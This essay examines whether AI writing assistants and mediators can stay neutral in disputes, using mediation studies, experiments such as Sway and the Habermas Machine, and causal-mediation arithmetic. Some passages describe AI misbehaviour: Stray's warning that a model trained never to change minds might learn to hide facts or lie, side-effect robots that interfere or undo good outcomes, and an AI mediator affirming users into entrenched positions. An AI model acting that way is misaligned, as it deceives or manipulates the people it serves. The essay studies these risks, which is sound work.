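Having no standard of civility isn't neutral either, because hostility also silences people. *Toxic comments associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (2023), by Ivan Smirnov and colleagues, links toxic messages on editors' personal discussion pages to a fall in those editors' activity. This is a correlation, and the researchers identified toxic messages with Perspective, an automatic tool that Kambhatla and colleagues caution reflects only one notion of toxicity. But abuse plausibly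 drives some people away. If the landlord were the abusive one, a tenant without an assistant might give up the deposit to avoid another message. This is a reason not to abandon civility altogether, but it doesn't answer Sanders's or Young's point that a particular standard can favour the people who set it.

A second reply is that nobody has to accept a suggestion. An assistant the tenant can ignore is much less coercive than one that blocks or edits messages. But people in the gun-law chats accepted most rewordings unchanged, so a designer's idea of civility can spread without compulsion. And if the assistant flags one dialect more often, people who use it get more interruptions and more hints that they write badly, even if they refuse every suggestion.

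Some designs change what the reader sees without asking the writer to change anything. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) presents a browser extension that lets readers describe content they find distressing, then blurs or rewrites it for them and marks everything it has changed. Its users were avoiding things like phobia triggers, not angry messages in a dispute. In a dispute, the same approach would let the landlord choose to read a softer version while the tenant's own words stayed on record. The tenant wouldn't have to sound calm, but the landlord might miss how serious the message was.

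The most useful reply is that an assistant can remove insults and keep anger that the tenant has confirmed. "You knew the boiler was broken, and I am furious about it" loses only "you clown" and says outright what the insult implied. Srinivasan defends anger at a wrong, and that defence doesn't require the tenant to insult the landlord. In the made-up example, keeping the anger and the threat to sue also brought in the most money. The message may still lose some force, because a composed sentence about fury can sound less furious than an outburst.

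With those changes, it is no longer clear that an assistant favours the more powerful side. It may mainly help the person whose message would otherwise have put the reader off, who in the deposit dispute is the tenant. But the assistant still has to distinguish anger from abuse, and people from different backgrounds will disagree about the difference. It also can't remove the injustice Srinivasan describes, because a wronged tenant still has to send a calm message to be sure of being heard, even if the assistant makes that message easier to write.

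## Do mediators, human or AI, stay out of the substance when they speak?

Anyone with both versions of a message can check what a rewriting assistant changed, but a mediator's own messages have no original to compare them with. A mediator who asks the landlord "Could you return half?" instead of "What were the deductions for?" moves the conversation towards a particular sum without distorting anyone's words. Researchers have studied human mediators doing this since the 1980s, and their findings provide a more realistic standard for an AI than perfect neutrality.

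### How questions steered a divorce settlement

*Selective Facilitation* (Greatbatch and Dingwall, 1989) draws on tape recordings of 45 sessions at a British divorce mediation service, involving three mediators who were all experienced social workers. The paper follows about 13 minutes of one session. The couple, Paul and Hazel, had two children under five and had already agreed on custody, visits and child support, but not on what to do with their two houses. Hazel wanted to stay in the family home with the children and perhaps take in lodgers. Paul, who was staying with his sister, wanted to sell both houses so that each of them could buy somewhere else.

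The second house, in Britvale, had tenants. When Hazel mentioned it, the mediator asked Paul, "You can't live in the house in Britvale?" Paul said that the tenants would be difficult to remove. The mediator asked if he was sure, and he conceded that owners who need a house to live in can apply for an eviction. She then asked whether he would like to live there. He said he would like it empty so that he could sell it for a capital sum.

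So the mediator stopped asking about Paul living there and asked whether having one property each would be "an equal division". Paul answered that the family home was worth much more. The mediator wondered aloud whether Hazel might be entitled to a larger share because her father had paid off the mortgage, but Hazel herself rejected that argument. When Paul objected that emptying the Britvale house could take up to a year, the mediator replied that a sale would take that long too.

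The mediator returned to the idea of one house each at least six times. She never asked Paul how much the two sales would raise, or what he and Hazel could each buy with the money. Later, Paul worried that Hazel couldn't afford to run the family home and that the children would suffer. The mediator told him, "you're not proposing to take their home away." Paul had proposed selling the home, but he could hardly reply that he was proposing to take it away from them.

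Greatbatch and Dingwall call it selective facilitation when a mediator helps the parties talk through one outcome and gives them little chance to discuss another. They contrast it with the routine work of running a meeting, such as keeping people on the topic and deciding when to stop. A single sentence can both run the meeting and favour an outcome. Towards the end, just after Hazel had accepted a plan that Paul had not, the mediator made a seemingly routine offer to summarise the discussion in a letter, which could also help the plan along.

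None of her remarks would have looked partial on its own. If Paul had complained, she could have said that she was only asking a question, mentioning a possibility or summing up his position. Greatbatch and Dingwall conclude that she kept her formal neutrality throughout, but they doubt her substantive neutrality. Her preference shows only in the pattern of what she followed up and what she let drop. An AI mediator could show the same pattern even if a filter removed every message that stated an opinion.

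Greatbatch and Dingwall object to steering that clients can't see, or that reflects a mediator's personal preferences when no one can hold the mediator to account. They don't accuse this mediator of acting unethically, or claim that the couple would have reached a different outcome if the mediator had explored a sale. Hazel was arguably the weaker party, and the children may have been better off staying where they were. Some of the mediators Greatbatch and Dingwall quote believe that strict neutrality between unequal people lets the stronger one exploit the other.

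One session can't show how common the practice is, but the researchers report that the mediators in their recordings regularly pressed for some options over others. In another session from the same project, a mediator tried to talk one person out of an offer that the other would have accepted.

### Who speaks first, and whom the mediator helps

The order in which people speak can also affect the substance. Cobb and Rifkin (1991), in *Practice and Paradox*, drew on more than 30 recorded sessions from community mediation programmes in western Massachusetts and on interviews with 15 mediators. They studied neutrality as something mediators do with people's stories, not as an attitude they hold. In their account, whoever speaks first establishes what the dispute is about and who is at fault, and the other person tends to respond to that story instead of telling their own.

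Whoever speaks first in a mediation can put the other person on the defensive. If a tenant begins with three weeks without heating, the landlord has to start by defending the boiler, and the damaged kitchen may then sound like an excuse. The same may happen to the tenant's complaint about the heating if the landlord goes first. A mediator doesn't correct this by giving both people equal time and never interrupting. An AI could collect both accounts privately before showing either, which should help, but it would still have to decide which one to summarise first.

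The mediators Cobb and Rifkin interviewed said they needed some standard of fairness, but they couldn't name one. Anyone writing instructions for an AI mediator faces the same difficulty.

Mediators may also respond differently to the same story depending on who tells it. People automatically associate social groups with particular traits, a tendency called implicit bias. In *Implicit Bias and the Illusion of Mediator Neutrality*, Izumi (2010) applied research on this bias to mediators and concluded that people neither clearly understand neutrality nor achieve it in practice. Izumi argued from psychology and did not measure what mediators do, and psychologists have since disagreed about how well tests of implicit bias predict behaviour. Language models show prejudice against speakers of African American English, which gives some reason to expect a similar problem in AI mediators.

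People in a mediation seldom accuse the mediator of bias to the mediator's face. In *Disputing Neutrality When Mediation Empowerment Is Perceived as Bias*, Garcia, Vise and Whitaker analysed a rare exception, a filmed small-claims mediation, and looked at how the mediator's ordinary techniques might have given a disputant the impression of bias. Summarising someone's story, putting their position into words or attending to their feelings can all look like favouritism if one person gets more of it. This was a single case, but it suggests that an absence of complaints is weak evidence that a mediator was even-handed.

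### What happened when mediators offered solutions

A mediator can ask the parties for settlement ideas or propose some. For the Maryland Judiciary's *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016), researchers studied small-claims cases to find out which approach works better. These cases are about as close to the deposit dispute as this research gets. Observers sat in on real sessions and recorded what the mediators did, and the parties filled in questionnaires before and after.

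The researchers grouped the mediators' behaviour into strategies. Reflecting meant restating people's emotions and interests. Eliciting meant asking them to think of solutions. Offering or telling meant supplying opinions or solutions. The Maryland Judiciary points out in a short summary that most mediators use several of these strategies, so they are not types of mediator.

A related study, the Maryland Judiciary's *Effectiveness of Mediator Strategies in Custody Mediation*, used similar methods on disputes over children and also collected data six months after the last session. According to the Resolution Systems Institute, a non-profit that studies mediation in courts, the findings from the two settings were broadly similar. Outcomes were generally better when mediators did more reflecting and eliciting, and worse when they did more directing, offering and telling. Outcomes were also worse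 when mediators spent more time in caucus (private meetings with one side). *What works in alternative dispute resolution*, a journal article on the small-claims cases, reports that eliciting solutions from the parties had the widest range of benefits.

The researchers couldn't assign strategies to mediators at random. If mediators start proposing terms because talks are already failing, proposals would look more harmful than they are. The studies also measured people's attitudes and what became of their cases, not whether the right person got the money. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that a mediator has to propose terms to be useful.

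In the Maryland data, the approach mediators said they followed also did not fully predict how they behaved during mediation. Similarly, an AI instructed to be facilitative may not behave that way.

### An AI mediator that proposes terms

Hale and Gratch's experiment with the quarrel over a basketball jersey can be used to compare an AI with human mediators on this point. The 164 people who played the seller had either GPT-5, another crowd-worker, or nobody as a mediator.

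| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Disputes that ended with someone walking away | 47.3% | 58.0% | 54.2% |
| Mediator's messages per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | – |
| Share of opportunities used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | 7% | – |

The AI handled emotion well. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion in the sellers' messages averaged 0.24 just before the AI spoke and 0.18 just after. The human mediators' messages made no significant difference.

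Tempers might have cooled without mediation, since a mediator tends to step in when things are at their worst. To test this, Hale and Gratch had the AI mark the points in the unmediated disputes where it would have intervened, and they found no significant drop there. But the emotions were rated by another language model, whose ratings agreed moderately with people's for anger (correlation 0.58) and hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03), so the combined score is a rough measure.

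The share of disputes that ended in a walk-away did not differ significantly between groups, but the groups were too small for this to show much. Compared with having no mediator, the AI could plausibly have reduced walk-aways by as much as 25 percentage points or increased them by as much as 11.

The suggested trade-offs contained a lot of substance. In one message, the AI asked whether the two sides would accept a deal in which the buyer apologises and the seller takes down a review and "provides a 20% store credit". It also offered a full refund as an alternative, if the buyer returned the jersey and paid for the shipping. In the scenario, the parties had to choose between no refund, a partial refund and a full one, with no mention of store credit or return postage. One of the human mediators, by contrast, told the parties that they "will have to make some compromises", which also pushes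 both sides to give something up but leaves them to work out what.

Hale and Gratch write that language models "may natively fit more into the camp of evaluative mediation", the style that includes proposing terms. "Natively" goes a little beyond their evidence, because they asked the mediators to help the parties find deals that were good for both. The instructions don't fully explain the gap, since the human mediators had the same task and the same information about each side's priorities, plus a bonus for success. But the human mediators were novices and may not have known how to use that information. The experiment can't show how often trained mediators would have proposed terms, or whether GPT-5 would have stopped if told to.

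Looking for deals that benefit both sides sounds neutral, but it can favour one of them. In the experiment, each side had 100 points to divide among the issues according to how much they cared about them. The buyer put 57 on getting a refund and 16 on having the seller's review taken down. The average seller put about 39 on avoiding a refund and 30 on having the buyer's review taken down. Here is how two possible deals would score with those priorities if both reviews came down and nobody apologised:

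| Deal | Buyer's points | Seller's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial refund | 44.5 | 49.8 | 94.3 |
| Full refund | 73.0 | 30.3 | 103.3 |

A mediator who wanted the highest total would push for the full refund, which would lower the seller's score by almost 20 points. The seller may think the buyer misread the listing and deserves nothing, but the total depends only on how much each side wants things, not on who is right.

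In practice, sellers don't seem to have done worse with the AI than with a human mediator. When the two sides' priorities differed a lot, sellers scored higher with the AI. The effect on the buyer's score was not significant, and the effect on the total narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). These comparisons left out the disputes with no mediator, so they don't show whether the AI changed who got what compared with no mediation.

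Other designs have the AI judge the arguments before it speaks. In *From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025), a language model assessed how fair and relevant each person's arguments were in hostile Reddit threads, then wrote a message to calm each thread down. The researchers used another model to simulate the users' responses. The simulated users became less toxic but hardly less argumentative, which is roughly what one would want from an assistant that affects only the process. But simulated users can't show whether real people would notice that the mediator found one side's claims unfair, or whether they would change their minds because of it.

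### When the mediator agrees with everyone in private

Mediators often speak to each person alone before bringing them together. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) used GPT-4o to build an AI for these preparatory talks. They asked 38 students to imagine that they shared a home with two other people and had to agree on chores, quiet hours and guests. The students prepared for eight to ten minutes, 20 with the AI and 18 with a professional human mediator.

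The AI's instructions were stricter than those in the jersey experiment. It was only to ask questions that would help people work out their own preferences, and its instructions included the line "Do not offer solutions". A second copy of the model checked each message before the student saw it.

The AI still took positions. In a published exchange, a student says they don't want to dust or vacuum. In two sentences, the AI judges the demand ("That's reasonable as a preference") and outlines a trade by advising the student to pair the preference with something they are willing to do.

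Overall, 36.6% of the AI's messages contained affirmation of this kind, compared with 18.9% of the human mediators'. Before and after the talk, the students rated how important each issue was to them on a five-point scale. The average rating rose by 0.20 among those who talked to the AI and fell by 0.36 among those who talked to a person. Bergen and Kraus interpret this as a sign that the AI's affirmation entrenched people in their positions. Consistent with this, the AI's users felt significantly better prepared to stay true to their principles after the talk, while the human mediators' clients did not.

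That interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The groups were small, and Bergen and Kraus don't report a test of whether the two changes differed significantly. The AI and the human mediators also differed in many ways besides how much they affirmed people. If the effect is real, though, an AI that privately tells both a tenant and a landlord that their own demands are reasonable would treat them equally but still make it harder for them to agree.

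The human mediators weren't neutral in this respect either. They changed people's priorities more than the AI did, but in the opposite direction, making people care less about each issue. Most mediators would probably prefer this result because it makes agreement easier to reach. Whether it is better for the tenant depends on whether they are owed the money, since a tenant with a strong claim to the whole deposit might regret becoming more flexible about it.

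In a second study, Bergen and Kraus told the AI to affirm people less and challenge them more. It asked questions like "What if your roommate sees this completely differently?" and got users to consider how likely they were to succeed. With 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%. The checking model flagged 22.2% of draft messages, up from 2.6% in the first study. Bergen and Kraus think the original checker missed the problem because each affirming message seemed acceptable on its own. A reviewer who read the remarks of Paul and Hazel's mediator one at a time could have made the same mistake.

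Bergen and Kraus made this change because the issues had become more important to people, but they don't report whether that still happened afterwards. The new questions may also influence people. Asking a tenant how likely they are to get the whole deposit back is a sensible way to prepare them, but it encourages them to ask for less.

### Sway and the students who became more moderate

Sway is a chat platform that pairs students who disagree about a topic chosen by their instructor, such as immigration or abortion. It has both an AI mediator and a rewriting assistant. Simon Cullen and Nicholas DiBella, philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, created it, and it is supported by Heterodox Academy, an organisation that promotes open debate at universities. It has grown quickly. EdScoop's *Universities test AI as debate aid for controversial topics* reported that about 3,000 students from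 30 institutions were testing it. Heterodox Academy's *Sway*, a leaflet for instructors, now reports more than 11,000 students at over 100 institutions.

An AI called Guide takes part in every chat. Cullen and DiBella say in *Philosophers Develop AI-Based Teaching Tool to Promote Constructive Disagreement* that it calms tense moments and makes sure both students get heard, but they consider its work on the students' reasoning more important. Guide asks challenging questions, points out hidden assumptions and inconsistencies, and supplies facts. The Arthur Vining Davis Foundations' *Faculty Use AI to Strengthen Civil Discourse in Higher Education* also quotes Cullen as saying that the AI focuses mainly on "argumentation". Guide therefore works on the substance of a discussion as well as the process, and its makers present it that way.

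The rewriting assistant is closer to that idea. When a student writes something unconstructive, Sway suggests a version that is supposed to keep the core meaning. Students can reject the suggestion, but Guide then joins the conversation, so they are a little less free to refuse than people were in the gun-law chats. Sway also blocks slurs and personal attacks. It flagged fewer than 0.4% of more than 250,000 messages as unconstructive, so most of the AI's influence on these chats must come from Guide.

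Dan Stone, a professor at Bowdoin College, told Bowdoin (2026) that the point of the programme was "not to change people's minds". But many students' opinions do change. Heterodox Academy's leaflet compares opinions before and after a chat, using more than 10,000 pairs of answers on 1,630 topics. Of the students who started at one extreme of the scale, 56% finished with a more moderate view (51.5% on polarising issues such as abortion and gender). Students were nearly five times as likely to moderate an extreme view as to harden a moderate one, and the share at the extremes fell by 23%. An earlier case study, Heterodox Academy's *How HxA Members Are Teaching Constructive Disagreement with Sway*, reports that partners' opinions moved about 1.5 points closer together on a seven-point scale.

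Neither publication mentions a control group, and without one these figures are hard to interpret. A student who starts at the end of the scale, say at 7 out of 7, can stay there or become more moderate, but can't become more extreme. People also don't answer a question the same way each time, even if their opinion hasn't changed.

A made-up example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose there are 700 students, with 100 holding a settled view at each point of a seven-point scale. None of them ever changes their mind. Each time they answer, half report their settled view, a quarter answer one point higher and a quarter one point lower. Anyone who would go past the end of the scale gives the end point instead. If they all answer twice, without talking to anybody in between, the results are:

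| First answer | Students | Second answer | Share who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| At an extreme (1 or 7) | 200 | 75 give a more moderate answer | 37.5% |
| Between the extremes (2 to 6) | 500 | 75 give an extreme answer | 15% |

More than a third of the students at the extremes seem to have become more moderate, and moderating their views seems two and a half times as likely as hardening them. Sway's figures are higher, at 56% and nearly five times, but part of them probably arose in the same way.

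Chance doesn't easily explain the fall in the share of students at the extremes. In the example, 75 students leave the extremes and 75 join them, so the total stays at 200. Sway's numbers are consistent with each other if about a quarter of students began at an extreme. Of every 100 students, 25 would start there, 14 would leave and about 8 would join, leaving 19. So something probably moved answers towards the middle. It could have been Guide, the other student's arguments or half an hour of thinking about the question. Students may also have wanted to seem open-minded after an exercise in constructive disagreement.

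The narrowing gap between partners has a similar problem. Sway matches students whose first answers differ, and some of those answers will have been further apart than the students' settled views. Those answers would have moved closer the next time anyone asked.

Two comparison groups would help to separate these explanations. One group of students would answer twice without a chat, to measure how much opinions seem to move on their own, and another would chat without Guide, to measure the effect of talking to someone who disagrees. Researchers could then attribute any further movement in the chats with Guide to the AI.

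That further movement might be small. In an experiment on immigration policy with 838 people, *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* compared a persuasive AI, human persuaders who were paid for success, and a fixed text. People in all three groups moved towards moderate positions, and how far they moved did not differ significantly between groups. If the researchers had tested only the AI, readers could easily have credited it with a change that a fixed text could also produce.

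Students seem to find Guide fair. In a survey of more than 3,500 of them, 87% agreed that it treated both sides with equal respect and 3% disagreed. Outside readers of transcripts also saw no bias towards either side. But Guide could be fair to both sides and still influence the substance by drawing everyone towards the middle, and neither student would have much reason to complain.

### How the Habermas Machine moved opinions

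Unlike Sway, the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements for a group to endorse, has been tested against a comparison group. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, describes experiments with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. Opinions moved closer together in groups that worked with the machine, but not in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. The machine's statements, or the process of criticising and revising them, therefore seem to have had an effect beyond exposure to other people's views.

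The researchers also found that support for the majority's position grew, even though the revised statements gave extra weight to the minority's criticisms. A statement can include a minority's concerns and still reach the majority's conclusion. Suppose four members of a group want to lower the voting age to 16 and one doesn't, because schools teach so little about politics. The machine might write, "We support lowering the voting age to 16, provided that schools first teach pupils how government works." The dissenter's concern takes up half the sentence, and may be enough to win their agreement to a change they opposed.

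Tessler and colleagues checked whether biases in the AI explained the shifts in opinion, and concluded that they did not. That is reassuring about political bias, but it doesn't mean the AI stayed out of the substance, because statements selected to win a group's agreement are likely to be persuasive, whichever position they favor.

The same team replicated its main findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public. Other researchers have since tried similar methods with off-the-shelf models. Bergen and Kraus describe a 2025 study by Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles, which found that ChatGPT 4.0 was the most effective at bringing participants' opinions into line with the proposals it generated. That is a success for someone building a tool to create consensus, but it would be a reason not to use the model for someone who wants an assistant to leave people's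 conclusions alone.

The philosopher Patrick Lin, commenting on Cullen and DiBella's article about Sway, brought up the Habermas Machine and suggested that some disputes may have no reasonable common ground, so seeking a compromise would be inappropriate. He asked whether the AI could recognise such disputes in advance or would treat every position as legitimate. The same question arises in smaller disputes. If the landlord had no right to keep any of the deposit, a system looking for a statement both sides would endorse might still propose returning half.

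## If a calmer conversation changes minds, has the assistant taken a side?

Suppose an assistant changes the tone of a tenant's message, and the landlord reads it instead of deleting it. The landlord then opens the tenant's dated photographs of the broken boiler and returns the whole deposit. It seems odd to say that the assistant took the tenant's side, since the photographs changed the landlord's mind. The strictest reading of "process-only" would still forbid the assistant's help, because it contributed to a change in the landlord's conclusion.

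### Why an assistant that changes no minds would be worse

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray considers the proposal that an AI should never persuade anyone of anything. In an experiment in early 2024, Yujin Potter and colleagues found that conversations with language models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, although nobody had told the models to persuade. Developers could probably build an AI that doesn't persuade by repeating that experiment and adjusting the model until voting intentions stopped changing.

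Stray objects that this training would produce a model that tries to stop people from changing their minds. The training would reward whatever kept opinions from changing, which might include arguing back, hiding important facts or lying. It would also penalise the model for repeating a good argument. People change their minds for good reasons and bad ones, and a training signal that records only the amount of change doesn't distinguish between them. So Stray doesn't consider the shift towards Biden evidence of bias until we know what caused it.

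The problem is an old one in AI safety. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, discussed how to stop a robot from causing side effects, such as knocking over a vase while carrying a box. An obvious solution is to penalise the robot for any difference between the present state of the room and its original state. But the robot would then resist changes made by anyone else. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the robot's total reward as

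reward for the task − β × (deviation from a baseline),

where β sets how heavily deviations count. They then showed in small simulated worlds how the choice of baseline can go wrong.

If the baseline is the starting state, the robot interferes. In one simulation, it took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a hungry person from eating it. An assistant that had to keep the landlord's opinion unchanged would have a similar reason to distract the landlord from the photographs.

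If the baseline is what would have happened without the robot, the robot may undo the good it has done. One robot earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, then put the vase back because it would have broken if the robot had done nothing. A dispute assistant with this baseline might calm the conversation, earn its reward for civility and then steer the landlord back to refusing, because the quarrel would have ended that way without its help.

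Krakovna and colleagues avoided both behaviours in their simulations by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and by using a better measure of deviation. That wouldn't fully solve the problem for an assistant, because their method also counts an action's delayed effects. It would still penalise a calming message that led the landlord to look at the photographs and change their mind.

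### Two routes from the assistant to the conclusion

An assistant can affect a conclusion by getting people to listen and respond to each other's reasons. It can also affect the conclusion through its own wording, what it chooses to mention, or the order it uses, as when a summary puts the boiler first and the kitchen last.

*Attitudes in an interpersonal context*, a review of the psychology, describes how attentive listening can make speakers less anxious and defensive and more open-minded. But *Listen for a change?*, the field experiment in which listening didn't seem to aid persuasion, suggests that its effect on what people conclude may be small. The 1,485 participants talked by video with trained canvassers, and the researchers randomised the good listening separately from a persuasive story about an immigrant. The story still affected attitudes five weeks later, with or without the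 good listening.

If that holds in disputes, a large change of opinion after an assistant joins is reason to suspect that something other than listening caused it. But the canvassers were listening to the people they hoped to persuade, while in the deposit dispute the tenant needs the landlord to listen.

Statisticians have a way to separate the two routes. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defined the natural direct effect, which for an assistant is

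E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))].

- Y is the conclusion, here the amount the landlord agrees to return.
- The first number in the brackets after Y is 1 if the assistant is present and 0 if it is absent.
- M is the quality of listening, and M(0) is the quality these people would have reached without the assistant.
- E means the average over many disputes.

Y(0, M(0)) is the result without an assistant. Y(1, M(0)) is the result if the assistant took part but the two people listened only as well as they would have without it. Any difference between the two must come from something other than better listening.

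In a made-up example with a £1,000 deposit, people listen well in 40% of disputes without the assistant and 70% with it. The table gives the average amount returned.

| | Poor listening | Good listening | Average over all disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | £400 | £600 | £480 |
| Assistant | £450 | £650 | £590 |

The assistant raises the average by £110. To find the direct effect, take the gap between the rows at each level of listening and weight it by how common that level is without the assistant:

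0.6 × (£450 − £400) + 0.4 × (£650 − £600) = £50.

The other £60 came from listening. Tenants and landlords would have good reason to ask about the £50, because it might have come from the assistant's habit of mentioning the boiler first.

### What the calculation assumes

Y(1, M(0)) describes a situation that never occurs, in which a pair has the assistant but listens as well as it would without it. As Pearl points out, observing it would require testing the same people twice, with and without the treatment. Researchers therefore have to estimate it from different people, and *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) sets out when this is possible.

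Even if the assistant is assigned at random, the quality of listening must be unrelated to anything else that affects the result, among otherwise similar disputes with the same treatment. Imai and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two news reports on a Ku Klux Klan rally. One presented the rally as a matter of free speech, and the other as a threat to public order. The original researchers thought the reports affected students' tolerance of the rally by changing how much they cared about public order. But only the reports were randomised, and students' concern for order might depend on political views that also affected their tolerance.

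In the same way, a landlord who knows the boiler was broken may both listen more patiently and pay more. The gap between £400 and £600 would then overstate the effect of listening, and the estimate of the direct effect could be wrong too.

The assistant also must not change anything else that affects both listening and the settlement. For example, an assistant that seemed official might make the landlord worry about a court case, and a worried landlord might pay closer attention and offer more money. Finally, *Sensitivity analysis for unobserved confounding of direct and indirect effects* (2017) explains that one person's treatment must not affect another person's result. A tenant and a landlord in the same conversation affect each other, so researchers would have to treat the pair as a single case.

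*Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) describes another approach, which avoids the impossible comparison by splitting a treatment into components that work through different routes. For an assistant, the components might be its calming phrases and its summaries.

### Is an assistant process-only if its direct effect is zero?

We could define a process-only assistant as one whose direct effect is zero. This would allow the photographs to persuade the landlord but rule out pressure from the assistant itself. Pearl makes a similar distinction for sex discrimination in hiring, where the legal question is whether an applicant's sex affected the decision directly, not whether it affected their qualifications.

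One of Pearl's own examples shows a gap in this definition. A patient takes aspirin only when receiving a certain treatment, and the treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the treatment is zero, because without the treatment the patient would take no aspirin.

Suppose an assistant waits until both people are listening well and then proposes that the landlord return £700. Without the assistant, these pairs always listen poorly and settle for £400. With it, they always listen well and accept the proposal. If they had listened equally well without a proposal, they would have settled for £500, so the proposal itself adds £200. Yet the direct effect is zero, because it is measured at the poor level of listening, where the assistant makes no proposal and the pairs settle for £400 either way.

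The solution is to calculate the direct effect at the improved level of listening as well:

E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1))] = £700 − £500 = £200.

Both versions should be close to zero. Even then, the assistant could be influencing outcomes in opposite directions that average to zero, for example by raising settlements for fluent writers and lowering them for everyone else.

Better listening can also favour one side. In the first example, all of the extra £60 that came through listening went to tenants. That would be a welcome result if tenants usually had better evidence, but listening may also help whoever tells the more moving story, including a tenant with a weak claim. An assistant could also improve only the landlord's listening and leave the tenant as inattentive as before. If researchers gave the pair a single score for "quality of listening", they could count all of this one-sided help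 as an acceptable indirect effect. They should at least measure each person's listening separately.

Choosing when to intervene creates a similar problem. If an assistant suggests a break just as the tenant brings up the boiler, the conversation may never return to it, even though "Let's take five minutes" contains no opinion. Stulberg (1981), in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, a defence of neutral mediators, warns that a mediator with a preferred outcome could order the topics to favour it, or schedule meetings when awkward participants can't come. Stulberg adds that even a neutral mediator isn't passive, since a mediator's mere presence changes how people behave. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) likewise recognises that a mediation process affects the balance of power just by existing.

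A designer who makes the assistant wait longer before stepping in also influences which arguments people hear, so staying silent doesn't avoid the problem. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues more generally that true political neutrality is neither fully attainable nor always desirable. For a dispute assistant, a practical response is to set the rules for intervening in advance and check whether the assistant interrupts one side's arguments more often.

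### Moving to the middle is a result

Suppose two people rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, one at 80 and the other at 20. The table shows three ways a conversation might change their ratings.

| | First person | Second person | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Both move towards the middle | 75 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Both move further apart | 85 | 15 | 50 | 70 |
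| Only the second person moves | 80 | 30 | 55 | 50 |

A researcher who looked only at the average would see a change only in the last row. In the second row, each person's opinion moved five points, and an assistant that caused this has influenced both conclusions without favouring either person. If Y were the pair's average opinion, even the direct effect would be zero.

People can easily mistake moderation for a neutral result because they associate it with being reasonable. Cato Unbound's *Against Moderate Politics* (2019) distinguishes moderation from tolerance, open-mindedness and willingness to compromise. A moderate seeks the middle of the positions on offer in their society at the time, and that middle may be neither true nor just. In the deposit dispute, the landlord could shift the midpoint by opening with a claim for £500 of damage on top of the deposit.

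Moving people to the middle can also protect the status quo. Kreiss and McGregor, in *A Review and Provocation*, argue that polarisation is often a sign of a democracy starting to confront inequality. If so, an AI that softens both sides' positions equally could still help preserve that inequality. People who think most polarisation comes from misunderstanding would welcome the same softening, so an assistant's designers can't avoid the disagreement by calling moderation a matter of process.

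Critics of the Habermas Machine make a related point. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Palomo Hernández argues that choosing what such a system optimises builds in a view of what deliberation is for. Volpe adds that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher it is named after, did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus.

A dispute can become calmer without people's positions becoming more moderate. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports that people felt warmer towards the other party after talking to a chatbot from that party that unexpectedly agreed with them, but their positions on the issues did not become more moderate. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, comments on one platform became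 less hostile while liberal and conservative commenters moved further apart. That study analysed what people posted, which may differ from what they believed, particularly if an AI helped write it.

Movement to the middle is not always suspect, though. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares the influence of language models with that of deliberative polls, in which members of the public hold organised discussions of an issue. The polls reduced partisan polarisation, but there was no sign that 4,088 conversations with language models did, even though about 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views. If careful discussion between people tends to moderate their views, an assistant that prevented this would be interfering too. It is therefore more sensible to compare an assistant's influence with that of good human discussion than to demand that it change no one's views, provided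 people can agree on which discussions were good.

### Judging the assistant by its conduct or by approval

Some people would require only that the assistant treat both sides alike, without trying to trace how it affects their conclusions. An assistant controls its own conduct much more than it controls what people conclude from a conversation. Equal treatment also never requires it to suppress a good argument.

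Current models may not meet even this standard. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) reports that in nearly 150,000 controlled conversations, language models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones. This held when users with different politics defended the same position, so agreement with the position can't fully explain it. Training on different political texts could largely remove the bias or reverse it. But a model without this bias could still press a tenant and a landlord equally hard to split the deposit, so equal treatment is better as a minimum requirement for neutrality than as a full definition of it.

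Another option is to let the two sides judge whether the AI is neutral. Stray prefers an AI whose answers win as much approval as possible, equally from both sides, which he calls "maximum equal approval". Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that the purpose of neutrality is to keep both sides' trust, so the two sides are the right people to ask. An approval standard also allows persuasion, as long as both sides think the AI presented the arguments fairly.

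The weakness of using approval as a test is that people can approve of influence they haven't noticed, as the students on Sway may have done. The test works better for a single answer, which people can read in full, than for a mediation, where the important question may never be asked.

### When should a mediator speak on the substance?

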